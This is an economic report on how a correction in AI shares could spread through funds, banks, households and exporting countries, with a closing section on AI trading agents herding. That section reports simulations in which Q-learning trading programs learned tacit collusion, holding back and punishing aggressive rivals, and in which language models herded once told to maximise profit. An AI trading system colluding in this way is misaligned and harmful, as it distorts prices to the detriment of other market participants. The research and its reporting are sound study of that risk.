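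Some funds have to trade this way every day. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises its investors a multiple of the market's daily return. To double the return, a fund with $100 of its own money can hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $180 and the fund's own money shrinks to $80, so it has to sell $20 of shares to bring its holdings back to twice its own money. In April, IMF staff warned that these funds and sellers of options could make share prices more volatile.

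### Funds facing withdrawals

A fund that has borrowed nothing may also have to sell if its investors want their money back. A fund that holds only large companies' shares can sell them in seconds, but risky bonds and loans are harder to sell.

Suppose such a fund has 20 in cash and 80 in bonds that are hard to sell. Investors with 30 in the fund withdraw their money, so it pays out its cash and needs another 10. If it can sell bonds quickly only at a 20% discount, it has to sell bonds worth 12.50 to raise that 10. The remaining investors, who had 70 in the fund, are left with 67.50. Investors who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw first.

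Most private credit funds avoid this problem by locking up investors' money for years. Semiliquid funds allow some withdrawals, but often cap them at about 5% of the fund each quarter. In April, IMF staff found that the mismatch between easy withdrawals and hard-to-sell loans was mostly confined to semiliquid funds, which suggested that the danger to the whole system was contained. A cap on withdrawals protects the fund, but an investor who needs cash may sell something else instead, such as technology shares.

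Pension funds and insurers face few sudden withdrawals, but they can still run short of cash. They use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. When a contract's value moves against them, they have to hand over cash as security, often within a day. Vamvakidis and Wu write that these institutions have increased their holdings of both derivatives and assets that are hard to sell.

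A pension fund might have 60% of its assets in shares and bonds that it can sell quickly and 40% in private loans and property. If it has to raise cash equal to 15% of its assets, it sells shares and bonds, and the loans and property rise to 47% of what remains. This makes the next demand for cash harder to meet. Any private loans it holds to data-centre companies may lose value at the same time.

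### Would banks keep lending?

IMF staff test whether banks could survive a shock by estimating each bank's losses in a bad economy and comparing its remaining capital with what regulators require. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under this year's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below the requirements, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Vamvakidis and Wu.

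IMF staff's tests suggest that the banking system as a whole would remain adequately capitalised after a further rise in bond yields and in an "AI-led correction scenario", according to GFSR passages quoted by the World Socialist Web Site.

A bank that falls below its capital requirement has not necessarily failed, but it may lend less. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 12, and regulators require capital equal to 10% of its loans. If it loses 4, it has loans of 96 and capital of 8, or about 8.3%. To get back to 10%, it can raise 1.60 from shareholders or shrink its loans to 80. Raising money is harder when share prices have just fallen. If the bank shrinks its loans instead, it cuts another 16 of credit to companies and households that may have nothing to do with AI.

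The increase from 18% to 22% is a bad sign, but it may partly reflect a change in the scenario. Banks can look weaker because they have taken more risk or because the staff assumed a worse recession.

Some of the risk comes from banks' loans to nonbanks. In October 2025 the IMF put US and European banks' exposure to hedge funds, private credit and other nonbanks at $4.5 trillion, or about 9% of their loans on average, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF flags $4.5tn bank exposure to hedge funds and private credit*. A few banks' exposures were more than five times their capital. The October 2026 GFSR found that US banks' loans to nonbanks had grown by another 18% this year, and their exposures to private equity and private credit by 30%.

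Banks are usually well protected against losses on these loans. Suppose a private credit fund raises 100 from investors, borrows 50 from a bank, and lends all of it to companies. If the fund loses 20% of that money, its investors lose 30, but the remaining 120 still easily covers the bank's 50. The bank loses money only if the fund loses more than two-thirds of what it lent. This helps explain why IMF staff wrote that the exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own".

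The bank may instead have to lend more than it wanted to. Many funds have credit lines, which let them borrow up to an agreed limit at any time. If companies draw on the loans that private credit funds have promised them, the funds may draw on their own credit lines. The banks then have less to lend to others just as credit is becoming scarce. This is slower and less dramatic than a bank collapse, but it could deepen a recession.

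### Households would spend less

People tend to spend less when their shares lose value, even if they don't sell them. Economists call this the wealth effect. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in October 2025 that a sharp fall in markets "would dent wealth and curb consumption", according to Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025).

The effect could be larger now than after the dot-com bubble because the stock market is larger relative to the economy. In January, the IMF put the value of US shares at 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would destroy wealth equal to about 45% of annual output, compared with about 26% then.

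By most US estimates of the wealth effect, households cut their annual spending by 2 to 5 cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If US households bear 60% of the loss from a 20% fall in the market and cut spending by 3 cents per dollar, their annual spending will fall by about 0.8% of GDP. If the market were only as large relative to GDP as it was in 2001, the same calculation would give about 0.5%. Foreign investors and institutions would bear the rest of the loss. Vamvakidis said in October that foreign exposure to US assets, especially those linked to AI, had never been higher.

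Fortune (2026) reports that US households' exposure to shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, and that the BIS also warns that a large fall in AI shares could reduce consumption more sharply than past falls did. The starting year exaggerates the change a little, because share prices in 2010 had not yet recovered from the financial crisis.

The richest tenth of US households own close to 90% of the shares held by households. They can lose a lot without having to cut their spending, so the wealth effect may be at the low end of the estimates. In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell by a third and the US economy still grew. But households then had unusually large savings left over from the pandemic, which they no longer have.

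### Companies would invest less

Lower share prices also make it harder for companies to raise money, and disappointing AI profits would give them less reason to invest. The BIS says AI investment is giving growth significant support, which the economy would lose if companies cut back.

Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, estimates in GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* that about a third of US economic growth is related to AI capital spending. If that share applied to the 2.3% US growth that IMF staff forecast for 2026, AI spending would account for about 0.8 percentage points.

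The United States could lose this growth even if spending doesn't fall. The five largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $340 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If they spend as much in total in 2027 as in 2026, they will keep as many builders and chip makers in work, but their spending will no longer add to growth.

A cut in spending would do more damage. If the five companies reduced their $755 billion of spending by a quarter, the cut would be about $190 billion, or about 0.6% of US GDP. US output would fall by less than that because hyperscalers import much of their equipment. If half of the cut fell on imports, US output would drop by about 0.3%, and foreign suppliers would lose about $95 billion in sales.

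### What do the IMF's scenarios suggest?

IMF staff concluded in the October GFSR that an AI crash could reduce global GDP, investment and consumption by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. When companies build fewer data centres, investment falls immediately, and their suppliers' workers and shareholders then have less to spend. Some of the damage would appear only a year or two after the crash, because households adjust slowly and projects already under way take time to finish.

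The IMF's October 2025 World Economic Outlook estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. A reduction of that size would lower the current growth forecast for 2027 from 3.4% to 3.0%, which would be a noticeable slowdown but not close to a recession.

The household and investment estimates above give a similar figure. A 20% fall in US shares and a one-quarter cut in hyperscalers' spending would together reduce US GDP by about 1.1%. Because the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, this would directly reduce world output by about 0.3%. Effects on foreign suppliers and shareholders would add to the loss, while interest rate cuts could reduce it. The estimate is very rough. If households cut their spending by 5 cents for each dollar they lost, instead of 3, the US loss would be about 1.7%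 of GDP.

Georgieva estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point to annual growth over the coming decade, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). If she is right, the loss in the moderate scenario would be smaller than one year of those gains. But she also describes a severe case, in which a correction spreads through AI companies' debts and investments in one another to lenders and investors elsewhere. The moderate scenario is a poor guide to the damage in that case, because once lenders ran short of capital, the damage could grow much faster than share prices fell.

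Several shocks could also hit at once. The IMF's table of contents shows that the risk box in the October WEO includes a scenario combining trouble in commodity and bond markets. Another jump in oil prices could make a fall in AI shares worse, because central banks would be less willing to cut interest rates while inflation was rising.

In November, Georgieva said the IMF did not expect a major correction "at this point" but did expect the market to correct "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*.

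### What happened in 2000 and 2008

US shares lost about half their value after the dot-com bubble and a little more during the 2008 financial crisis, but the 2008 crisis did far more damage to the economy.

| | 2000–2002 share crash | 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Fall in US GDP from peak to trough | about 0.3% | about 4% |
| Highest US unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |
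| US bank failures over three years | 18 (2001–2003) | 322 (2008–2010) |

The 2000 and 2008 crashes differed mainly in who bore the losses. In 2000, most fell on people and funds that had bought shares with their own money. In 2008, banks and other lenders had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages and mortgage-backed securities. Much of that borrowing was short-term, so their own lenders could refuse within days to renew it.

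The same loss does far more harm at a bank with little capital. If households lose $100 billion on shares they own outright, they might spend about $3 billion less a year. If banks with no capital to spare lose $100 billion and cannot replace it, they have to cut their loans by $1 trillion to meet a 10% capital requirement.

The dot-com bust also involved a lot of debt, much of it owed by telecoms companies such as WorldCom, whose 2002 bankruptcy was then the largest in US history. The banking system still coped, so large losses on corporate debt do not always lead to a banking crisis.

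The BIS draws a more worrying lesson from earlier investment booms, which ended when investment fell, "inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). It says AI spending could likewise turn into "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint. Such a bust can happen without bank failures. Companies had built more telecoms capacity than they needed, so after 2000 they invested less for several years while demand caught up.

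In January, IMF staff judged that shares were less overvalued than before the dot-com crash because companies were earning more, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*. But they warned that many important AI companies were not listed on stock markets, so their debts could cause problems that investors did not see in the dot-com era. Without a daily share price to watch, lenders to these companies may learn of trouble only when a company misses a payment or needs new money.

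### Is there enough AI debt to cause a banking crisis?

AI debt is now large enough to compare with subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that set off the 2008 crisis. Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on those mortgages in 2007. AI and other advanced-computing companies took on more than $680 billion of new debt in 2026 alone, and the circular deals that IMF staff reviewed involved $650 billion. The last two figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

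The largest borrowers are much safer than subprime households were. *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market*, an AI-assisted article from The Culled Criterion, reports that the five largest hyperscalers paid nearly $6 billion in interest in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Even if that figure is only roughly right, it is small compared with their profits. Alphabet alone earned an average of $33 billion a quarter in 2025.

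The weaker borrowers could cause larger losses. If neoclouds, laboratories and data-centre companies owed $1 trillion, a third of it went into default, and lenders recovered 40% of the defaulted debt, they would lose $200 billion. US banks earned about $270 billion in 2024, so they could cover that loss with less than a year's profit even if they held all of the debt. By comparison, IMF staff estimated in 2010 that banks worldwide would write off $2.3 trillion because of the financial crisis.

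Losses of $200 billion could still cause individual lenders to fail, since some hold much more AI debt than others. These losses would add to those on shares and on loans to companies hurt by the recession. However, the largest US banks now have more than twice as much capital relative to their risks as in early 2009, and they depend less on short-term borrowing from other financial firms.

AI debt therefore looks large enough to make a fall in shares worse, but too small to cause another 2008 by itself. This could change within a few years. At the 2026 rate, companies would take on more than $2 trillion of new AI debt in three years. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* projects that over $1 trillion of AI debt will come from private credit, a market with about $3 trillion outstanding. If that happens, funds that now have a modest exposure to AI could come to depend on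 it, and so could the insurers, pension funds and banks that supply their money.

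## Which countries would an AI correction hit hardest?

South Korea and Taiwan would probably lose the most output, because they make much of the hardware inside AI data centres. Poorer countries with no AI industry might lose less but find the loss harder to bear. The October WEO includes a scenario in which a retreat from AI investment lowers world GDP by up to 0.4% by 2028, according to Yicai. A country's portion of that loss would depend on how much AI hardware it exports, how many shares in AI companies its people and institutions own, and how much it relies on foreign investors who sell everywhere when they lose money.

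Some countries have more than one of these exposures. Thailand's growth forecast rose because the country supplies AI hardware. But on 13 October, the Thai business newspaper Krungthep Turakij reported an IMF warning that an AI correction could weaken the baht and drive out foreign money.

### How concentrated is the growth?

The WEO's count of 32 economies that produce 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April, refers to projected growth, according to EconoTimes' *Emerging and Developing Asia Is Forecast to Outpace Global Growth Through 2027* (2026). War alone could have caused much of the drop, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the world depends on AI.

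Suppose ten countries each add 10 to world output. All ten are needed to reach 95% of the total increase of 100. If a war then makes two of them shrink by 10 each while the other eight grow as before, the total increase falls to 60, and only six countries are needed to reach 95% of it. Something similar happened in 2026. IMF staff expect Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3%, and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10%, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

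Another WEO figure is more useful for judging the danger to exporters. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Net demand normally means imports minus exports, so a country that imports $10 billion of chips, builds them into servers and exports the servers for $12 billion adds nothing to it.

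If two countries make up 75% of demand and both cut their purchases by 20%, exporters lose 15% of their sales even if everyone else buys as much as before. The two might not cut back together, though. Chinese companies and officials also want AI for strategic reasons, so their orders might not fall if American investors lost confidence.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, equal to 24% of its exports and 9% of its GDP. Its economy grew by only about 1% that year. IMF staff expect it to grow by 3.3% in 2026, mainly because of foreign demand for chips, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). Taiwan's exports rose by 35% in 2025, to $641 billion, and almost a third of them went to the United States.

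South Korea and Taiwan sell different kinds of chips. South Korea's largest chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, specialise in memory chips, whose prices swing widely. If buyers order 10% fewer chips and the price falls by 40%, revenue drops by 46%. Taiwan's largest company, TSMC, makes processors designed by Nvidia and others. Its prices are steadier, but it relies on a few customers whose orders depend on hyperscalers' spending.

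There are precedents for both a mild and a severe outcome. South Korea's chip exports fell by 24% in 2023, when memory prices collapsed, and its economy still grew by about 1.5%. But chips were then only about a sixth of its exports. In 2001, after the US dot-com bubble burst, the US economy grew slightly, but exports from Taiwan, one of its main suppliers, fell by 17%, and Taiwan's economy shrank by more than 1%.

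If AI shares fell but data-centre construction continued, exporters would suffer less, but Korean and Taiwanese investors would still be hurt. At the end of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix made up about a third of the value of the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, and TSMC made up more than 40% of Taiwan's. If TSMC's shares alone fell 30%, Taiwan's index would fall by about 12%.

IMF staff measured this exposure with beta, which shows how far a market usually moves when AI shares worldwide move by 1%. A market with a beta of 1.5 typically falls by 15% when AI shares fall by 10%. Asia's advanced economies have high betas and could suffer the heaviest losses, Yicai reports from the October GFSR briefing. Most emerging markets, Britain and the euro area have low betas. In most of these markets, beta has fallen this year. But beta is calculated from past trading, and markets that normally move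 separately often fall together in a panic.

Trading during the Bangkok meetings followed this pattern. On 13 October South Korea's Kospi fell as much as 7% and closed 5.5% lower, according to Fortune. Two days later Japan's Nikkei fell nearly 5% as investors worried about AI profits and US interest rates, according to AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026). Foreign investors had already been taking money out of South Korean technology shares.

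South Korea and Taiwan could at least withstand a bad year financially. At the end of 2025, South Korea's central bank held about $430 billion in foreign currency and Taiwan's held about $600 billion, and both economies own more foreign assets than they owe to foreigners. Weaker currencies would also make their exports cheaper, though that helps little if the buyers have stopped building data centres.

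### Funds that double daily returns

Leveraged exchange-traded funds could make share prices in Asia fall faster, because they have to sell shares after every fall to keep multiplying the daily return. They are popular with individual investors there. Since October 2025, the Hong Kong fund manager CSOP has offered one that doubles the daily return on SK Hynix shares.

After a 5.5% fall like the Kospi's on 13 October, a 2x leveraged fund with $1 billion of investors' money would have to sell $110 million of shares before the next day's trading. One such sale would have little effect on the price, since investors often trade more than $1 billion of Samsung shares in a day. Ten or twenty such funds could move the price, especially if they all sold just before the market closed.

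Funds that bet against the market add to this selling. Suppose an inverse fund has $100 and has bet $100 on a fall in prices. If prices fall by 10%, the fund gains $10 and has $110, but its bet now covers only $90 of shares. To raise the bet to $110, it has to sell another $20 of shares, the same amount a twofold fund with $100 would sell.

Risk managers think an AI selloff could leave banks that trade with leveraged funds more exposed in Asia than in the United States, according to Lai (2026), in *Asian dealers may be more exposed than US in AI selloff scenario*. Many of these funds do not buy shares themselves. Instead, a bank agrees to pay the fund double the shares' daily return and buys shares to cover that promise. When the fund cuts its position, the bank has to sell shares.

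South Korea's exchange doesn't let a share fall by more than 30% in a day, so an exchange-traded fund with twofold leverage can lose at most about 60% and should still be able to pay the bank. Taiwan's limit is 10%. But when a share reaches the limit, the bank may find no buyers and have to keep shares that could fall again the next morning. Hedge funds that have borrowed from the same bank to buy the same shares might default sooner than the exchange-traded funds.

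### Countries that own American AI shares

Britain and the euro area are exposed to losses abroad despite their low betas. Their investors, like those in many other places, bought far more shares in the largest US AI companies between 2022 and 2026. Georgieva warns that because of such holdings, losses in a severe correction "could spread around the world".

How much a fall in share prices would hurt depends on who owns the shares. Norway's government investment fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025 and had more than a third of its money in US shares. If those shares fell by 20%, the fund would lose about $140 billion, more than a quarter of Norway's annual GDP. But it has no debts to repay, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year, so the loss would eventually cut public spending by roughly $4 billion a year, which Norway could manage easily.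 By contrast, a household close to retirement has less time to wait for prices to recover.

### India

IMF officials warned in October that an AI correction could hit India and put its IT and back-office companies at risk, according to Business Today's *IMF warns AI market correction could hit India* (2026). India makes little AI hardware, so a cut in data-centre spending would do much less direct harm there than in South Korea or Taiwan. The larger risks to India are weaker demand for its services and a worldwide sell-off of risky assets.

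Indian IT and back-office companies write software, run computer systems and answer customer calls for foreign clients. They exported about $224 billion of services in the year to March 2025, according to the industry's trade body, Nasscom. That was nearly 6% of India's GDP, and slightly more than half of such exports go to the United States. If an American slowdown led US clients to cut orders by 10%, India would lose about $12 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. India could absorb that loss, since IMF staff expect its economy to grow by 7.0%, but a few cities would be hit heavily.

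India's software exports grew from about $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion in the year after the dot-com crash, partly because American companies sent work there to save money. The industry was tiny then and had plenty of room to grow, so that growth is only mildly reassuring.

The effect on Indian companies would depend heavily on why AI shares fell. If they fell because the technology could not do useful work, Indian companies would keep business they might otherwise have lost to AI. If they fell because competition had made good AI very cheap, Indian companies could lose that business just as their clients were cutting costs. The second case is a serious possibility, given how capable AI agents have become at writing software. IMF research cited by Georgieva found that employers' demand in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Indian companies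 could lose work to AI whether or not share prices fell, so not all of that loss would be damage from a correction.

### Would foreign investors leave India or return?

Some investors see India as protection against a fall in AI shares. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, argued in 2025 that money had left India for markets with more AI companies and might come back if those companies disappointed. Elara Securities, an Indian brokerage, counted $8.5 billion leaving India-focused funds in 2026 as investors moved into AI-linked markets, according to a second-hand summary by AskFuzz. If that is right, India has fewer foreign investors left who might pull out in a correction.

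Figures from 2025 support this view. Foreign investors sold about $18 billion more in Indian shares than they bought that year, yet the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies, rose by about 10% because Indian funds kept buying. By late 2025 foreigners held about 17% of the shares listed in India, the lowest level in more than a decade.

In a panic, though, investors may sell Indian shares without considering India's advantages. Many own them through funds that cover all emerging markets. India made up about 15% of the most widely used emerging-market index at the end of 2025. At that weight, a fund that copies the index has to sell about $15 of Indian shares for every $100 investors withdraw. Losses at TSMC and Samsung, which are in the same index, could therefore lead funds to sell Indian shares. In 2008, India's Sensex index lost 52% although Indian banks owned few American mortgages.

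Foreign selling also weakens the rupee, because departing investors exchange rupees for dollars. The currency fell by about 5% in 2025 and passed 90 to the dollar for the first time that December. A weaker rupee helps IT companies, which earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees. If a company earns $100 and has costs of 6,800 rupees, its profit grows from 1,700 to 2,200 rupees when the dollar rises from 85 to 90 rupees. But a weaker rupee raises costs for almost everyone else, because India imports nearly 90% of its oil and oil is above $100 a barrel.

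Companies that borrowed in dollars would also suffer. India is the largest market for private credit among emerging economies, Business Today reported in April, and global lenders usually make such loans in dollars or other major currencies. If the rupee fell against those currencies, a company that earns rupees would need more of them for every payment.

India has good defences against a sudden outflow. Its central bank held almost $700 billion in foreign currency at the end of 2025. If foreign investors sold about $40 billion of Indian shares, 5% of their holdings, and took all the money out of the country, the central bank could supply the dollars from less than 6% of its reserves. The IMF (2025) also found that Indian banks and companies had adequate capital and that few loans were going unpaid.

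### Why could countries that missed the boom still lose?

According to Global Times, energy importers with little connection to the technology industry, including many low-income countries, face the worst combination of higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. IMF staff expect growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026. These countries have few AI jobs or shares to lose, but many of them need foreign money.

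Much of that money comes from investment funds and other nonbanks. IMF staff found in April that foreign nonbanks react more strongly to changes in global risk than local ones do. A fund that loses money on AI shares may sell Kenyan or Pakistani bonds to pay investors who want to withdraw, even if nothing has changed in either country. In March 2020 foreign investors took about $83 billion out of emerging markets, according to the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group. Much of the money returned after the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero. The Fed could not easily do that with inflation as high as it is now.

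Vamvakidis and Wu warn that recent shocks have used up some of these countries' defences. Suppose a country imports $2 billion of goods a month and has $6 billion in reserves, enough for three months. Higher oil prices raise its import bill to $2.5 billion a month, and it covers the difference from its reserves. After six months it has $3 billion left. If foreign investors then withdraw $2 billion, the remaining $1 billion will pay for about 12 days of imports.

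The spread, the extra yield that investors demand on emerging-market bonds, is still fairly low, which may reflect confidence but also leaves it a lot of room to rise. If the US yield is 5% and a government's spread is 3 percentage points, the government borrows at 8%. If the spread doubled during an AI correction, the government would pay 10% even if the US yield fell to 4%. On new borrowing worth 10% of GDP, that would cost an extra 0.2% of GDP a year. Investors could also refuse to lend at all, which would be a greater danger.

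Local banks could spread the damage, because in many of these countries they are the government's main lenders. When government bonds lose value, the banks have less capital and may lend less to businesses. IMF staff reportedly also worry about cuts in foreign aid, which leave low-income countries with less money for emergencies.

Many larger emerging economies are in better shape than in past panics. In *Good Policies (and Good Luck) Helped Emerging Economies Better Resist Shocks*, Bolhuis, Roy and colleagues credit stronger government finances, more reliable central banks and larger local-currency bond markets. A government that borrows in its own currency does not owe more when that currency falls. The poorest countries benefit least from this progress, since many still borrow mainly in dollars.

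An AI correction could help oil importers if a weaker world economy brought down oil prices. In 2008 oil fell from more than $140 a barrel to less than $40 in about five months. Prices would probably fall less this time if the Strait of Hormuz were still closed. A country with only 12 days of imports in reserve also could not wait five months for relief.

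## Could AI trading systems cause a crash by all reacting at once?

AI trading systems could plausibly cause a sudden, short crash if many of them sold on the same signal while other investors stopped buying. No official investigation has yet blamed a real crash on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as trading with little human supervision. Warnings of such a crash are based on simulations and on past crashes that involved older trading programs.

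Economists call it herding when many investors or trading systems make the same trade at the same time. Herding can happen without borrowing, unlike forced sales by indebted investors.

### Adrian's warning

A flash crash is a collapse in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. In July 2026, Adrian wrote that future flash crashes may have less to do with faulty code than with "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information", according to a copy of his post on interest.co.nz. He also cited IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones, which makes price swings larger when many models respond to similar signals.

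A coding error usually hurts mainly the firm that made it. In August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in 45 minutes, but the rest of the market kept trading. If many firms' systems all sell while working as intended, there is no error to correct.

Adrian published the post on 23 July, while he headed the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, according to Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times*. He stepped down on 31 August, before the October GFSR came out. Lawder had reported in June that he would leave. In late November he was an IMF adviser and still counted AI among the threats to financial stability, according to Jeffery (2026), in *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*.

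Other central bankers have given similar warnings. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility and set off a meltdown if they acted identically, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). In November, Fed governor Michael Barr warned about traders relying on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

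### How similar orders add up

If trading systems act independently, most of their orders cancel out. Suppose there are N systems, each as likely to buy as to sell, and each places an order of typical size σ. The typical difference between all the buying and all the selling is:

net order = √(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)) × σ

The correlation, ρ, measures how closely any two systems' orders match. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

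With 100 independent systems, the typical net order is 10σ. If every order is the same size, about 55 systems are on one side and 45 on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical net order is about 71σ, or roughly 86 systems selling and 14 buying. The market then has to absorb about seven times as much, even though the number and size of the systems haven't changed.

Even a weak similarity matters. With a correlation of only 0.1, the net order is 33σ, more than three times the independent figure.

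Adding more systems does not solve the problem, because the part of each decision that the systems share never cancels out. The typical net order from 10,000 systems is only 1% of all their orders combined if they decide independently, but about 71% if their decisions have a correlation of 0.5.

The number of AI suppliers can matter more than the number of firms. If 100 firms use 20 different models, and firms with the same model always place the same order, the typical net order is about 22σ. If they use only four models, it is 50σ.

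How far the price falls also depends on how many people are willing to buy. Suppose a net sale of 10σ lowers the price by 0.1%, and the effect grows in proportion to the sale. A sale of 71σ then lowers the price by about 0.7%, which few people would call a crash. But if nine-tenths of the usual buyers withdraw, the same sale lowers it by about 7%.

### Why would the systems react alike?

Firms that use different models can still make the same trade if they have similar goals. Many funds try to keep the swings in their value below a set level. A fund with a limit of 10% a year might put all its money in shares when share prices swing by 10%, and only half when they swing by 20%. If price swings double, every fund with this rule sells half of its shares, whatever software it uses.

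In August 2007, several hedge funds that used mathematical models to pick shares lost heavily within a few days, even though the wider market was fairly calm at first. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares the other funds also held and led them to sell too. The funds had built their models separately, but from similar data and research.

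Fast trading makes shared information more dangerous because nobody has time to check it. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered once people learned that the report was false. Trading programs that scanned news for alarming words probably contributed to the fall. Today's language models are far better at judging whether a report is credible, but if most trading systems use the same few models, a convincing false report could fool all of them.

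The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how buyers can disappear. US regulators found that a mutual fund had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500. The program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading looked like strong demand, so the mutual fund's program sold faster.

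Buyers' offers in that market fell to less than 1% of that morning's level, and US share indices fell by as much as about 9% before recovering most of the loss within roughly half an hour. Some programs had shut down because prices were moving too fast, which was sensible for each firm but left almost nobody to buy.

### What did the IMF find in 2024?

The IMF examined AI trading in a chapter of its October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report. IMF staff interviewed investors and regulators and concluded that most uses of AI extended older machine-learning methods. The IMF treated larger changes to markets as a medium- to long-term concern.

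The staff also looked at exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose their holdings. These funds replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas ordinary actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, a possible sign of herding. But these funds were a tiny part of the market, and their frequent trading doesn't show that they were making the same trades.

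According to the chapter, AI could also improve risk management, make assets easier to trade and help regulators watch the market. The staff found some evidence that AI helps prices adjust correctly. No person can read the minutes of a Fed meeting in 15 seconds, but since 2017 the movement of US share prices in the 15 seconds after publication had become a better guide to their direction 15 minutes later.

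Herding can make prices more accurate. If bad news really makes a company worth 10% less, a hundred systems that sell at once bring the price to the right level sooner. They do harm when the news is false, or when their selling pushes the price well below what the company is worth.

### How do AI traders behave in experiments?

Language models have mostly been less prone to price bubbles than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) tested them in a well-known laboratory market where traders know what the asset is worth. Human traders in this market often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. The language models kept the price close to the true value, whether all the traders were copies of one model or several models competed.

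But the models' strategies also varied less than people's did. This similarity is harmless when everyone knows the right price, but nobody knows what AI companies will earn in ten years. Suppose 100 investors each typically misjudge a share's value by 20%. Their average estimate will typically be off by about 2% if their errors are independent, but by about 14% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

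Hansen and Lee tested herding more directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). Each language model received a private hint about an asset's value and could also see what earlier traders had done. The models relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people did in the original experiment. However, when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models herded when herding was profitable. Copying earlier trades is sometimes the best choice because those trades can reveal what other traders know.

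A company that builds a trading agent will almost certainly tell it to make money, so the result with the profit instruction may be a better guide to real markets than the calmer result without it.

In an experiment that the ECB described in May 2026, two kinds of AI acted as investors in a fund and decided whether to stay or withdraw their money. One kind used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one pays. These programs withdrew far too often. Language models were less prone to such runs, but the ECB found their behaviour varied and was hard to predict.

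The ECB attributes the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Suppose leaving the fund always pays 1, while staying pays 1.20 with a 95% chance and nothing if there is a default, which has a 5% chance. Staying is better because it pays 1.14 on average. But if a program has learned this average and gives each new result a weight of 20%, one default lowers its estimate to 0.91. The program then usually leaves, so it gets few new results that could correct the estimate. Programs invested in the same fund experience the same default, so they may all make this error together.

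The experiments had conflicting results on whether AI makes runs more likely, and the type of system seems to explain much of the difference. All of them used simplified markets without real money, so they can show that herding is possible, but not how often it would happen on a stock exchange.

Real trading offers a little evidence that language models don't all trade alike. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the same instructions and market data. After about two weeks, one had gained roughly 22% and another had lost more than 60%. But one contest is a tiny sample, borrowing magnified the differences in returns, and the models might still have made the same trades in an emergency.

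### Coordination is different from herding

Systems that herd would make the same trade even if they were unaware of one another, while systems that coordinate adjust to how the others respond, which they can do without exchanging messages.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found such coordination in a simulated market (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). Their Q-learning programs received private information about an asset. A program that traded heavily on this information would have earned more at first, but it would have moved the price and reduced profits for all of them. The programs learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have by competing.

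The simulations produced this restraint in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to trade aggressively for a while after a price movement suggested that one of them had stopped holding back. This punishment made it unprofitable to stop holding back. In other markets, the programs gave up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses, much like the fund investors in the ECB's experiment. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

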